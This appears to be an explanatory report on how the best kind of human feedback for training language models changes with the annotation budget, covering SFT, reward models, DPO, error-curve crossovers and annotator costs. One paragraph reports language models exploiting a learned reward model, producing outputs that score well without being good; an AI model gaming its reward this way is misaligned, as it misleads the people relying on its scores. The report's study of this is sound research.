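# How the best kind of human feedback changes with the annotation budget

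## Five kinds of human feedback and how a model learns from each

Human feedback is information that people give a machine-learning system about what they want from it. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect it after the model has learned from a large amount of ordinary text. By then the model can plausibly continue almost any text, and feedback teaches it to answer requests well. Researchers in robotics and game-playing use feedback similarly, but the output is a course of action. People can write the desired output themselves, choose the better of two outputs, score an output, explain its faults, or correct it.

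A team with a fixed budget must decide which of these kinds of feedback to collect. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) describe the situation a developer usually faces. The team has prompts (requests for the model to answer) but no annotated data for its task, and it cannot use the same part of its budget for two formats. The budget may be measured in items, working minutes or money. The choice of unit matters because writing an answer takes longer than clicking on an option.

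### One flawed answer

Suppose the prompt is "Write a short note telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11", and the model writes "Dear residents, maintenance will affect the water supply this week. We apologise for any inconvenience." The note is polite but nearly useless because it omits the day and the hours.

| Format | What a person might supply |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A note written from scratch: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11. Please fill a jug beforehand." |
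| Comparison | "The second is better", after seeing another draft that gives the day and hours but runs to four paragraphs |
| Rating | 2 out of 5 |
| Critique | "It leaves out the day and the hours, which are all the residents need to know." |
| Edit | "Dear residents, the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11. We apologise for any inconvenience." |

Only the demonstration requires no model output to start from. Demonstrations and edits also require someone who can do the task, whereas a person who could never write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the trade: passive judgement is the least demanding for the annotator, but it often carries less information than something the annotator makes. (They use "critique" for a verdict on a single output, often just good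 or bad, which is closer to a rating than to the written critique in the table.)

### Learning from demonstrations

Training on demonstrations goes by the name of supervised finetuning (SFT). The model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make the demonstrated answers more probable. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

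Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer a person wrote for it, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection. The probability that the model $\pi$ produces $y$ in response to $x$ is $\pi(y\mid x)$. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9.

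Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the residents' note that the annotator wrote. The loss contains no bad answers, so the vague note becomes less likely only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

### Learning from comparisons

A comparison names a winner and gives no target to imitate. To learn from it, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden quality, its reward, and that people tend to choose the answer with the higher one. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

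$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The rewards of the two answers, $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, are written $r_1$ and $r_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, people prefer each answer half the time. They prefer the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same formula by giving each answer a positive "strength". The probability that a person prefers an answer is its share of the pair's total strength, and its reward is the logarithm of its strength.

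Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model, $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of comparisons. The loss falls as the reward model puts the winner further above the loser. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, so comparisons alone never reveal whether both answers were good or both were dreadful.

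In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the sequence that became standard in the field: SFT on demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

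A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that, for any given reward, the best model under the drift penalty has a known form. It is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

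$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting or reference model, $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

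$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio $\rho$ for that model. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. Both ratios start at one, so the model initially ranks the two answers equally. Each step then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Training on comparisons, by DPO or a similar method, is called preference finetuning.

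### Learning from ratings

A rating is already a number, so a reward model can learn to predict it directly. This is ordinary regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}}(r_\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i) - v_i\big)^2$$

where $v_i$ is the score that a person gave to answer $y_i$, and $n$ is the number of ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models in this way on five-point scores for helpfulness. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did the equivalent for simulated robots and vehicles: they asked that the predicted rewards of all the steps in a stretch of behaviour add up to its score from 1 to 10.

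Unlike a comparison, a rating places a draft on an absolute scale. But ratings are coarse, so two drafts may both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better. The scale also depends on what each annotator means by a 3.

### Turning critiques and edits into training data

None of the losses described so far can use a paragraph of criticism directly. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) turns the critique into a demonstration that the model writes under the person's guidance. The model receives its own answer together with the critique and writes several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the critique, and the model is then trained on the chosen revisions with SFT. The method depends on a model that can act on criticism. When *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) asked models to remove particular offensive words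 from a sentence, only the largest ones, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded with any regularity. That was a limit of the GPT-3 generation, and models have improved greatly since.

Critiques can also be used to train a model to write its own. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write two to ten sentences about each answer and had a separate group edit answers based on those comments. They then trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers to follow them, so that the two models together could improve new answers without human help.

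Edits are the most versatile of the five. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use one edit in three ways:

- The corrected text can be an SFT target, exactly like a demonstration.
- The pair of texts can be a comparison, with the edited version as winner and the original as loser, and DPO applies.
- The amount of editing can be a cost. A model learns to predict how much a person would change an answer, and reinforcement learning then pushes that cost down.

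The choice among them matters when people edit lazily. If a busy user fixes the date in the residents' note but leaves the clumsy phrasing, SFT teaches the model the clumsy phrasing too, while training on the comparison teaches it only that the new version is better than the old one. Wang, Zeng and their co-workers found that their editing model often returned the original text unchanged, probably because human edits preserve most of the tokens, so copying gives a low loss. To counter this, they added comparisons in which a good edit was preferred to an unchanged copy.

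### Feedback as a choice among options

With four loss functions and several conversions, it is hard to say which format teaches more. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied a common measure. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, some of which the person never explicitly sees:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

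The set of options is $\mathcal{C}$, and $c^*$ is the one the person picks. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the output or behaviour it stands for, because only outputs and behaviours have rewards. Here $\beta$ has a new meaning and measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always picking the best option.

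When the options are two outputs and $\beta = 1$, the formula is again the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the outputs the person could have produced. For an edit, they are the original and the corrected version. For a critique, they are the remarks the person could have made, and each remark stands for all the outputs consistent with it. For example, "leave out the apology" stands for every note without an apology. Ratings fit the formula less neatly. Jeon and colleagues cover only two-point ratings, praise or punishment, which they treat as a choice between what the machine did and what the person had expected it to do.

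The formula lets us compare the formats on a common scale. If the person never errs, a comparison establishes one inequality, that the winner's reward is at least as high as the loser's. A demonstration chosen from 1,000 possible outputs establishes 999. Measured in bits, a choice between two options conveys at most one, and a choice among 1,000 conveys at most about ten. These figures are upper limits, because many of the 999 inequalities will be redundant and the count assumes that the person, in effect, weighed all the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward.

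This also applies to SFT, although its loss contains no reward term. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from expert behaviour. They also improved SFT models by extracting the implied rewards and training on them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, used a different derivation to reach a similar conclusion under a particular measure of the distance between model and expert. On their account, SFT and DPO both search among models that are optimal for some reward, but the data push the model in different directions.

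### The claim about budgets

A demonstration gives many inequalities at once, but they all place the same output above the others and leave the order of the others open. A comparison gives only one inequality, but it can rank any two outputs, including two mediocre ones. This suggests that demonstrations should teach more when the budget is small and comparisons more when it is large. The general claim is that the better of two formats can change with the budget. If so, their curves would cross on a plot of the error remaining after training against the amount spent.

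The claim that the best feedback shifts from demonstrations to comparisons as the budget grows has at least three versions, and they are not equally well supported. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person teaching a reward on small grid maps and found that demonstrations were better early on, while comparisons were better later for fine-tuning the estimate. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward strictly further than unlimited demonstrations do. With only five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it down most, so their reversal compares a handful of queries with an idealised limit. Raghavendra and colleagues worked with language models and found that SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. With more examples, the best mixture shifted towards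 comparisons, but comparisons without any demonstrations still did poorly and did not overtake pure demonstrations.

Formats can differ in price or noise without the best format changing with the budget. Suppose that the error falls with the square root of the number of items for both formats, from the same starting point, and that a comparison costs half as much as a demonstration. Comparisons then leave about 30% less error for the same money, whether the budget is a hundred dollars or a million. Noise also gives one format a fixed advantage if it only multiplies the number of items needed by a constant. An experiment at a single budget cannot distinguish a fixed advantage from one that disappears as the budget grows. Telling them apart requires measurements at several budgets and error curves that differ in shape.

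## When the ranking of two kinds of feedback can change with the budget

A simple model shows which differences in shape make two error curves cross. Suppose that a team spends its whole budget $B$ on one format $f$, and that the error left after training is

$$E_f(B) = \text{floor}_f + a_f\left(\frac{\text{price}_f}{B}\right)^{p_f}$$

The price is the cost of one item, so $B/\text{price}_f$ is the number of items the team can buy. The floor is the error that would remain however many items the team bought in this format. The rest is the reducible error, which shrinks with more items at a rate set by the exponent $p_f$. Buying four times as many items halves the reducible error if the exponent is 1/2 and quarters it if the exponent is 1. The constant $a_f$ is the reducible error after one item.

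*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed work on how error falls as training data grow, and found that this form, a power law with a floor, often fits best. However, in one study of decision trees, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 of 86 cases and the power law in only 13.

If two formats have the same floor and the same exponent $p$, the difference between their errors is

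$$E_1(B)-E_2(B)=\frac{a_1\,\text{price}_1^{\,p}-a_2\,\text{price}_2^{\,p}}{B^{\,p}}$$

The budget appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of the gap but never its sign. If two formats differ only in price or in how much noise raises $a_f$, the same format is better at every budget. This may be true of ratings and comparisons, since their errors shrink at the same rate under standard assumptions.

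### A worked example

In this invented example, a demonstration costs \$20, and $n$ demonstrations leave an error of $0.10 + 0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A comparison costs \$2, and $n$ comparisons leave an error of $0.02 + 3/\sqrt{n}$. One demonstration leaves far less error than one comparison, but demonstrations can't bring the error below 0.10, while the limit for comparisons is 0.02.

| Budget | Items bought (demonstrations / comparisons) | Error with demonstrations | Error with comparisons | Error with demonstrations if their floor were also 0.02 |
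|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 / 100 | 0.258 | 0.320 | 0.178 |
| $630 | 31 / 315 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.109 |
| $5,000 | 250 / 2,500 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.052 |

With a budget of $B$ dollars, the reducible error is about $2.24/\sqrt{B}$ for demonstrations and $4.24/\sqrt{B}$ for comparisons. The curves meet near \$630, where the difference between these equals the 0.08 difference between the floors. Below that budget, demonstrations have lower error because they remove more error per dollar. At \$5,000, demonstrations have almost no reducible error left, while comparisons are still improving.

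In the last column, the two error floors are equal, and the ranking no longer changes with the budget. Demonstrations leave 47% less reducible error than comparisons at every budget. If comparisons cost less than about 56 cents each, the ranking would reverse, again at every budget.

With the original floors, the crossover does depend heavily on price. It falls to about \$90 if a comparison costs \$1 and rises to about \$2,200 if it costs \$4, so a crossover reported without its prices is of little use to anyone who pays different ones.

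### Four causes of a crossover

Within this model and its simplest extensions, the curves can cross for four reasons:

- The floors differ. The format with the higher floor must also have less reducible error for the same money, or it will trail at every budget.
- The exponents differ. If the floors are equal, the format with the larger exponent wins eventually. The crossing may fall below the price of a single item, in which case nobody will ever see it.
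- One format has a fixed set-up cost, such as writing guidelines or training annotators. Suppose the floors are equal and comparisons cost 40 cents, so that they would lead throughout. If they also need $300 of preparation, demonstrations lead up to about $1,070.
- One format teaches nothing below some minimum amount of data.

Unequal floors have produced a crossover in practice, though between two qualities of label rather than two of the five formats. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on yes-or-no questions. They priced accurate labels at \$1 each in a fictitious currency and less reliable labels from a small model at \$0.10. Buying only cheap labels was best with \$64 or less, a mixture was best at \$256 to \$512, and only accurate labels were worth buying from \$1,024. The trained models soon learned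 all they could from the cheap labels, including their errors. The cheap option won at small budgets here, whereas the expensive one did in the invented example, so price alone does not determine which format to choose at a small budget. This report's model also doesn't cover mixtures, because it assumes that a team buys only one format.

Theory gives some reason to expect unequal exponents, but in the opposite direction from the usual claim that comparisons win at large budgets. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner who copies an expert wherever possible falls short of that expert by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. For comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound that shrinks at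 the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving a small error takes about four times as many. If nothing else differed, comparisons might lead at small budgets and demonstrations at large ones. These are worst-case results, and they measure different errors, since the first is the shortfall from the expert and the second is the shortfall from the best possible result. Even so, the case for comparisons at large budgets has to rest on the floors rather than on these rates.

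When both floors and exponents differ, the ranking can change twice. If the demonstrations in the invented example instead left an error of $0.10 + 2/n$, comparisons would have the lower error for budgets below about $150, demonstrations from there to about $1,660, and comparisons again above that.

The evidence for a minimum amount of data is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on comparisons made by a larger "gold" reward model instead of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while making four passes over the same data made no difference. At \$2 a comparison, a minimum of 2,000 comparisons would raise the crossover budget in the invented example from \$630 to \$4,000.

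Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar set-up with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. One smooth curve fitted the whole range closely, so the threshold is probably not general. The best true reward they could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and a square root fitted much worse, but they did not test a power law with a floor.

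The set-up cost of one kind of feedback can also be spending on another kind. Raghavendra and colleagues found that, on mathematical tasks, spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before collecting comparisons made the comparisons significantly more useful.

### Why imitation has a floor

The regret of a model trained on demonstrations has two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}})-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi_{\text{best}})-J(\pi_E)\big]+\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

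Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_{\text{best}}$ the best possible behaviour, $\pi_E$ the expert's behaviour and $\hat\pi$ the model's. More demonstrations shrink the second bracket. The first bracket is the expert's own regret, which copying the expert does not reduce.

The bound from Rajaraman and colleagues applies to the second bracket. It is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log N/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in the task, and they showed that no method can do much better in the worst case. The factor $H^2$ means that long tasks can require much more data, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the amount of data need not grow with the length of the task if the total reward of an attempt stays within a fixed range and the class of models is not too complex. Their result holds for training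 with the logarithmic loss, which SFT also uses.

Neither result helps with the first bracket. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), in the worst case imitation is essentially equivalent to learning the expert's whole distribution of trajectories. That distribution includes the expert's mistakes, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes copying them as a core limitation of imitation.

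However, imitators sometimes do better than everyone they imitate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did this through low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose its most probable moves more often than the players did. If ten players blunder in different positions, the most common move in each position is usually sound. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works when errors are uncorrelated. It also describes two other routes, which are learning from specialists who mostly keep to their own fields and combining pieces of knowledge when the data are varied enough. None of these routes removes a mistake that everyone makes. If every annotator forgets to tell residents to fill a jug before the water goes off, the model will learn to leave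 that out too.

Other methods add information about which demonstrators or demonstrations are better. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) infers how skilled each demonstrator is and can, under certain conditions, recover the best behaviour from imperfect examples. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) ranks poor demonstrations, learns a reward that explains the ranking, and then optimises that reward to outperform the best demonstration. A companion paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), shows that this can succeed if the learned reward is accurate enough. These two methods don't rely on demonstrations alone, because a ranking is a set of comparisons. The lowest error reachable with demonstrations depends on the training method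 as well as the annotators, and it may be well below the average annotator's error.

### Judging and producing

The main reason to expect a lower floor for comparisons is that people can often recognise work they could not have produced. Meta's developers reported this from experience in *Llama 2* (2023). They at first preferred demonstrations but came to see them as "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators", who could still usefully compare answers better than their own. They did not measure either floor.

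*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the asymmetry between writing and judging to search. A writer has to find a good answer among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge assesses only one. Anyone with a reliable judge could produce good answers by testing candidates, if the search were practical. For creative work the judge is only approximate, so selection raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good answer. The size of the gap depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes three gaps, one between recognising a fact and recalling it, one between checking a solution and finding it, and an aesthetic one that is hard to measure objectively. The gap is tiny for the note to residents, because anyone who notices that the hours are missing can add them.

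A separate claim is that a *model* learns to judge outputs more easily than to produce them. This would make each comparison more effective, but it would not lower the floor. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested the claim by training models in two ways to summarise posts, both using the same set of human comparisons. The offline version ran DPO directly on the comparisons. The online version trained a reward model on them, had the language model write 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version used no new human judgements, yet it won by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size they tried.

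Swamy and his co-authors argue that a reward model helps because a good one is simpler than a good writer, so it takes fewer comparisons to learn. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It disappeared when the score was the overlap with a reference summary, since a model that could compute that score could also write the summary. This is good evidence about how to use comparisons but weak evidence about whether to collect them, because both versions used the same ones. Swamy and his co-authors also expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data, whereas a difference in floors would remain.

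A model trained with DPO doubles as a reward model, since the change in an answer's probability serves as its score, but it usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model, and the reason is in dispute. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, which counts against the explanation that it struggles because it must learn to do both. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, but never produced a correct route. They attribute its usual weakness to a reliance on the exact words of an answer, which misleads it when someone paraphrases or translates the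 text.

### Comparisons have floors too

If annotators favour long answers, a model trained on a million of their comparisons will learn to write long answers. More data averages out random errors but not a bias that the annotators share. Similarly, adding more of the cheap labels that Mallen and Belrose used eventually stopped helping.

Even error-free comparisons can mislead, because they don't record how much better the winner was. Suppose a model cannot tell which notices need detail and must use one style for all of them. A terse style is slightly better for two notices in three and much worse for the third, so it wins most comparisons even though a fuller style is better on average. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there are goals for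 which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies the model has. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) likewise shows that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone, because they don't show how to weigh a loss on one prompt against a gain on another.

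Disagreement between annotators causes a related problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction a method achieves with the highest average possible. In the worst case, DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of that maximum, depending on which pairs people compare. Nash Learning from Human Feedback has a much better guarantee on the same kind of data, so this floor, too, depends partly on the algorithm. All three results concern worst cases and give no estimate of the floor in an ordinary project.

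Exploitation of the reward model is another source of error, but more data does reduce it. When Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against a learned reward model, the true reward rose at first and then fell, as the language model found outputs that scored well without being good. Training the reward model on more comparisons improved the true reward and reduced this exploitation. Aouad and colleagues add that the amount of optimisation a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data helps slowly. Both studies treated another model's verdicts as the truth, so human bias could not appear in them, but a real project has to deal with both human bias and exploitation.

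Comparisons probably have the lower error floor when annotators judge much better than they write and share few biases. The reverse could be true if annotators write well or are all misled by the same things.

### Why a crossover is hard to measure

Near a crossover, the two formats are almost equally good. In the invented example, their errors differ by no more than about 0.02 from \$400 to \$1,000. If repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, a team needs about 18 runs per format for a difference of 0.02 to reach two standard errors. Small budgets make differences harder to detect because results vary more between runs. In one set-up that Mallen and Belrose tried, accuracy varied by 7 percentage points between repeated runs at \$17 but by only 1 at \$4,097.

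Fitting curves and extrapolating them is cheaper, but it requires a good estimate of the floors, which only a large budget can provide. If the floor for demonstrations in the example were 0.08 rather than 0.10, the crossover would move from \$630 to about \$1,120. Extrapolation also depends on the curves declining smoothly, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classifiers, shows that they violate this pattern more often than researchers had thought.

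An experiment that stops at a small budget can miss a crossover. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and they warn that some crossings appear only with very large samples. That comparison was between algorithms trained on the same data, so it can't show how often the curves for two kinds of feedback cross, but the warning about sample size applies to them too.

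Whether the ranking changes with the budget also depends on the metric. Larian and colleagues report that, in maps of the rewards still consistent with the feedback, comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows. When they measured the volume of that set of rewards instead, demonstrations led at every budget, and comparisons only caught up. A metric that weights mistakes differently can move or remove the point where the ranking changes, but plotting the same average error on a different scale cannot.

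## Counting the cost of each kind of feedback

The budget at which the best kind of feedback changes depends on what each kind costs, so a team can't tell which kind suits its budget without knowing the cost per item. Besides wages for writing or judging, the team has to pay to recruit and train annotators, check their work, collect repeat labels when one person's judgement is too unreliable, and generate the outputs that people judge. Published prices usually leave out some of these costs.

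### Items, minutes and dollars

The kind of feedback that improves a model most per item may not improve it most per minute of annotator time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks released, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. At typical wages, that is \$361 and \$86. Suppose that a professional's own work, used as a demonstration, improves a model as much as three comparisons do, and that each comparison takes 109 minutes. Comparisons would then improve the model more per minute, because the same people could make 3.7 of them in the time that one demonstration takes.

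Minutes are a good enough unit when the same people would give both kinds of feedback, because their hourly pay cancels out of the ratio of the two costs. Doubling their pay doubles the crossover budget in dollars but leaves it unchanged in minutes. Dollars matter when the two kinds of feedback need different people, for instance when only a specialist can write a good answer but a well-informed amateur can recognise one.

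Counting items is also ambiguous within a single format. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked specific passages. The marked passages let the researchers build an average of 10.4 training pairs from each item instead of one, which cut the annotation time per pair to about 44 seconds. But the pairs from each item all come from the same two answers to the same prompt, so they are probably less useful for training than the same number of separate comparisons.

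### Where the usual prices come from

Raghavendra and colleagues counted their main budgets in items, which treats a demonstration (a written example) and a comparison as costing the same. They also considered unequal costs, using human prices from earlier work of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison. They put the ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost between 2:1 and 1:1, but these prices give a ratio between about 0.75:1 and 1.5:1, so a demonstration may be cheaper than a comparison. A ratio of 2:1 does fit the synthetic data they made with the language model GPT-4o in early 2025, at \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per comparison. The error has little effect on their experiments, which also simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5.

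A bigger problem is that the two human prices are for different tasks. The price of a written example comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which lists about \$0.50, \$0.64 and \$1.00 per example for three datasets of short texts. For each example, a worker wrote a sentence that followed from a given text, contradicted it, or did neither. The price also covered checking. Writing a full answer to a user's request usually takes much longer.

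The price of a comparison is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). It is based on the rate Google Cloud's annotation service charged for classification, about \$0.11 per 50 words, and the average length of a forum post with two candidate summaries, 304 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and any premium for expertise.

The GDPval figures are a better guide to the ratio because they cover demonstrations and judgements on the same tasks. One demonstration took about as long as four judgements. However, the professionals reported their own completion times, while software recorded the judging times, and the tasks are far longer than most requests to a chatbot.

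### Working time and expertise

Crowd work remains cheap. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid workers \$18 an hour to judge short answers from a language model. They spent \$1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, or about 17 cents per judgement, which pays for at most 33 seconds of work at that wage. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels cost £0.41 per example, including platform fees. AI labels can cost nearly as much, at an estimated \$0.36 per example for a leading commercial model in the same paper.

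Experts cost far more, and their pay varies widely. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents written by a language model. They valued the lawyers' time at \$125 an hour for those who came through a data company and \$1,000 for those from large law firms, many of whom worked for free. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which is worth about \$4 at the lower rate and \$32 at the higher one. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys \$400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

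*The AI Training Rate Card*, a summary of advertised pay from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists \$300 an hour on one platform and \$24 on another for work in law, medicine and finance in late 2026. The jobs surely differ, so only part of the gap can come from platforms paying different prices for the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation, which comes to about \$50 an hour, and they note that people as experienced as those in their study probably cost more.

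Annotation time depends as much on the length of the material as on the format. Those lawyers took about two minutes per comparison, but experts comparing the GDPval deliverables took over an hour.

A critique may take several times as long as a bare comparison or hardly any longer, depending on how closely the annotator has already read the text. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took just under a minute to reach a verdict and then about five minutes to talk through their reasons. Marking passages in the long answers added only 9% to the time, probably because annotators already had to read them closely to choose carefully between them.

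Published timings also tend to be too low for budgeting. The time for a verdict in *PERSONAJUDGE* excludes every pause longer than 30 seconds, although an employer paying by the hour would pay for most of them. A budget has to cover the average time, and a median can be lower because slow cases have little effect on it. The lawyers' median was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring a document against a list of criteria. Their average over all judgements was about 4.8 minutes, higher than either median, even with records longer than half an hour excluded.

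### Training, checking and discarded work

Teams pay some costs before they collect the first item. For example, the professionals who worked on GDPval had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These costs barely grow with the number of items, so they add the most per item in small collections. If a team spends \$900 on training annotators, that adds \$9 to the price of each item in a collection of 100 and 9 cents in a collection of 10,000.

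Checking continues during the work. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews before it was used, and the average was five. Demonstrations need checking more than comparisons do, because a model trained by SFT will imitate any errors left in them.

Teams also pay for work they later throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers cost \$40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some of their answers, which raised the cost to \$93.33 per 100 usable examples. Carefully recruited local students cost \$68.75. The crowd cost less per 100 correct answers, at \$59.82 against \$85.13, but that measure is of little use to a team collecting new data, because the team can't pick out the correct answers without already knowing them.

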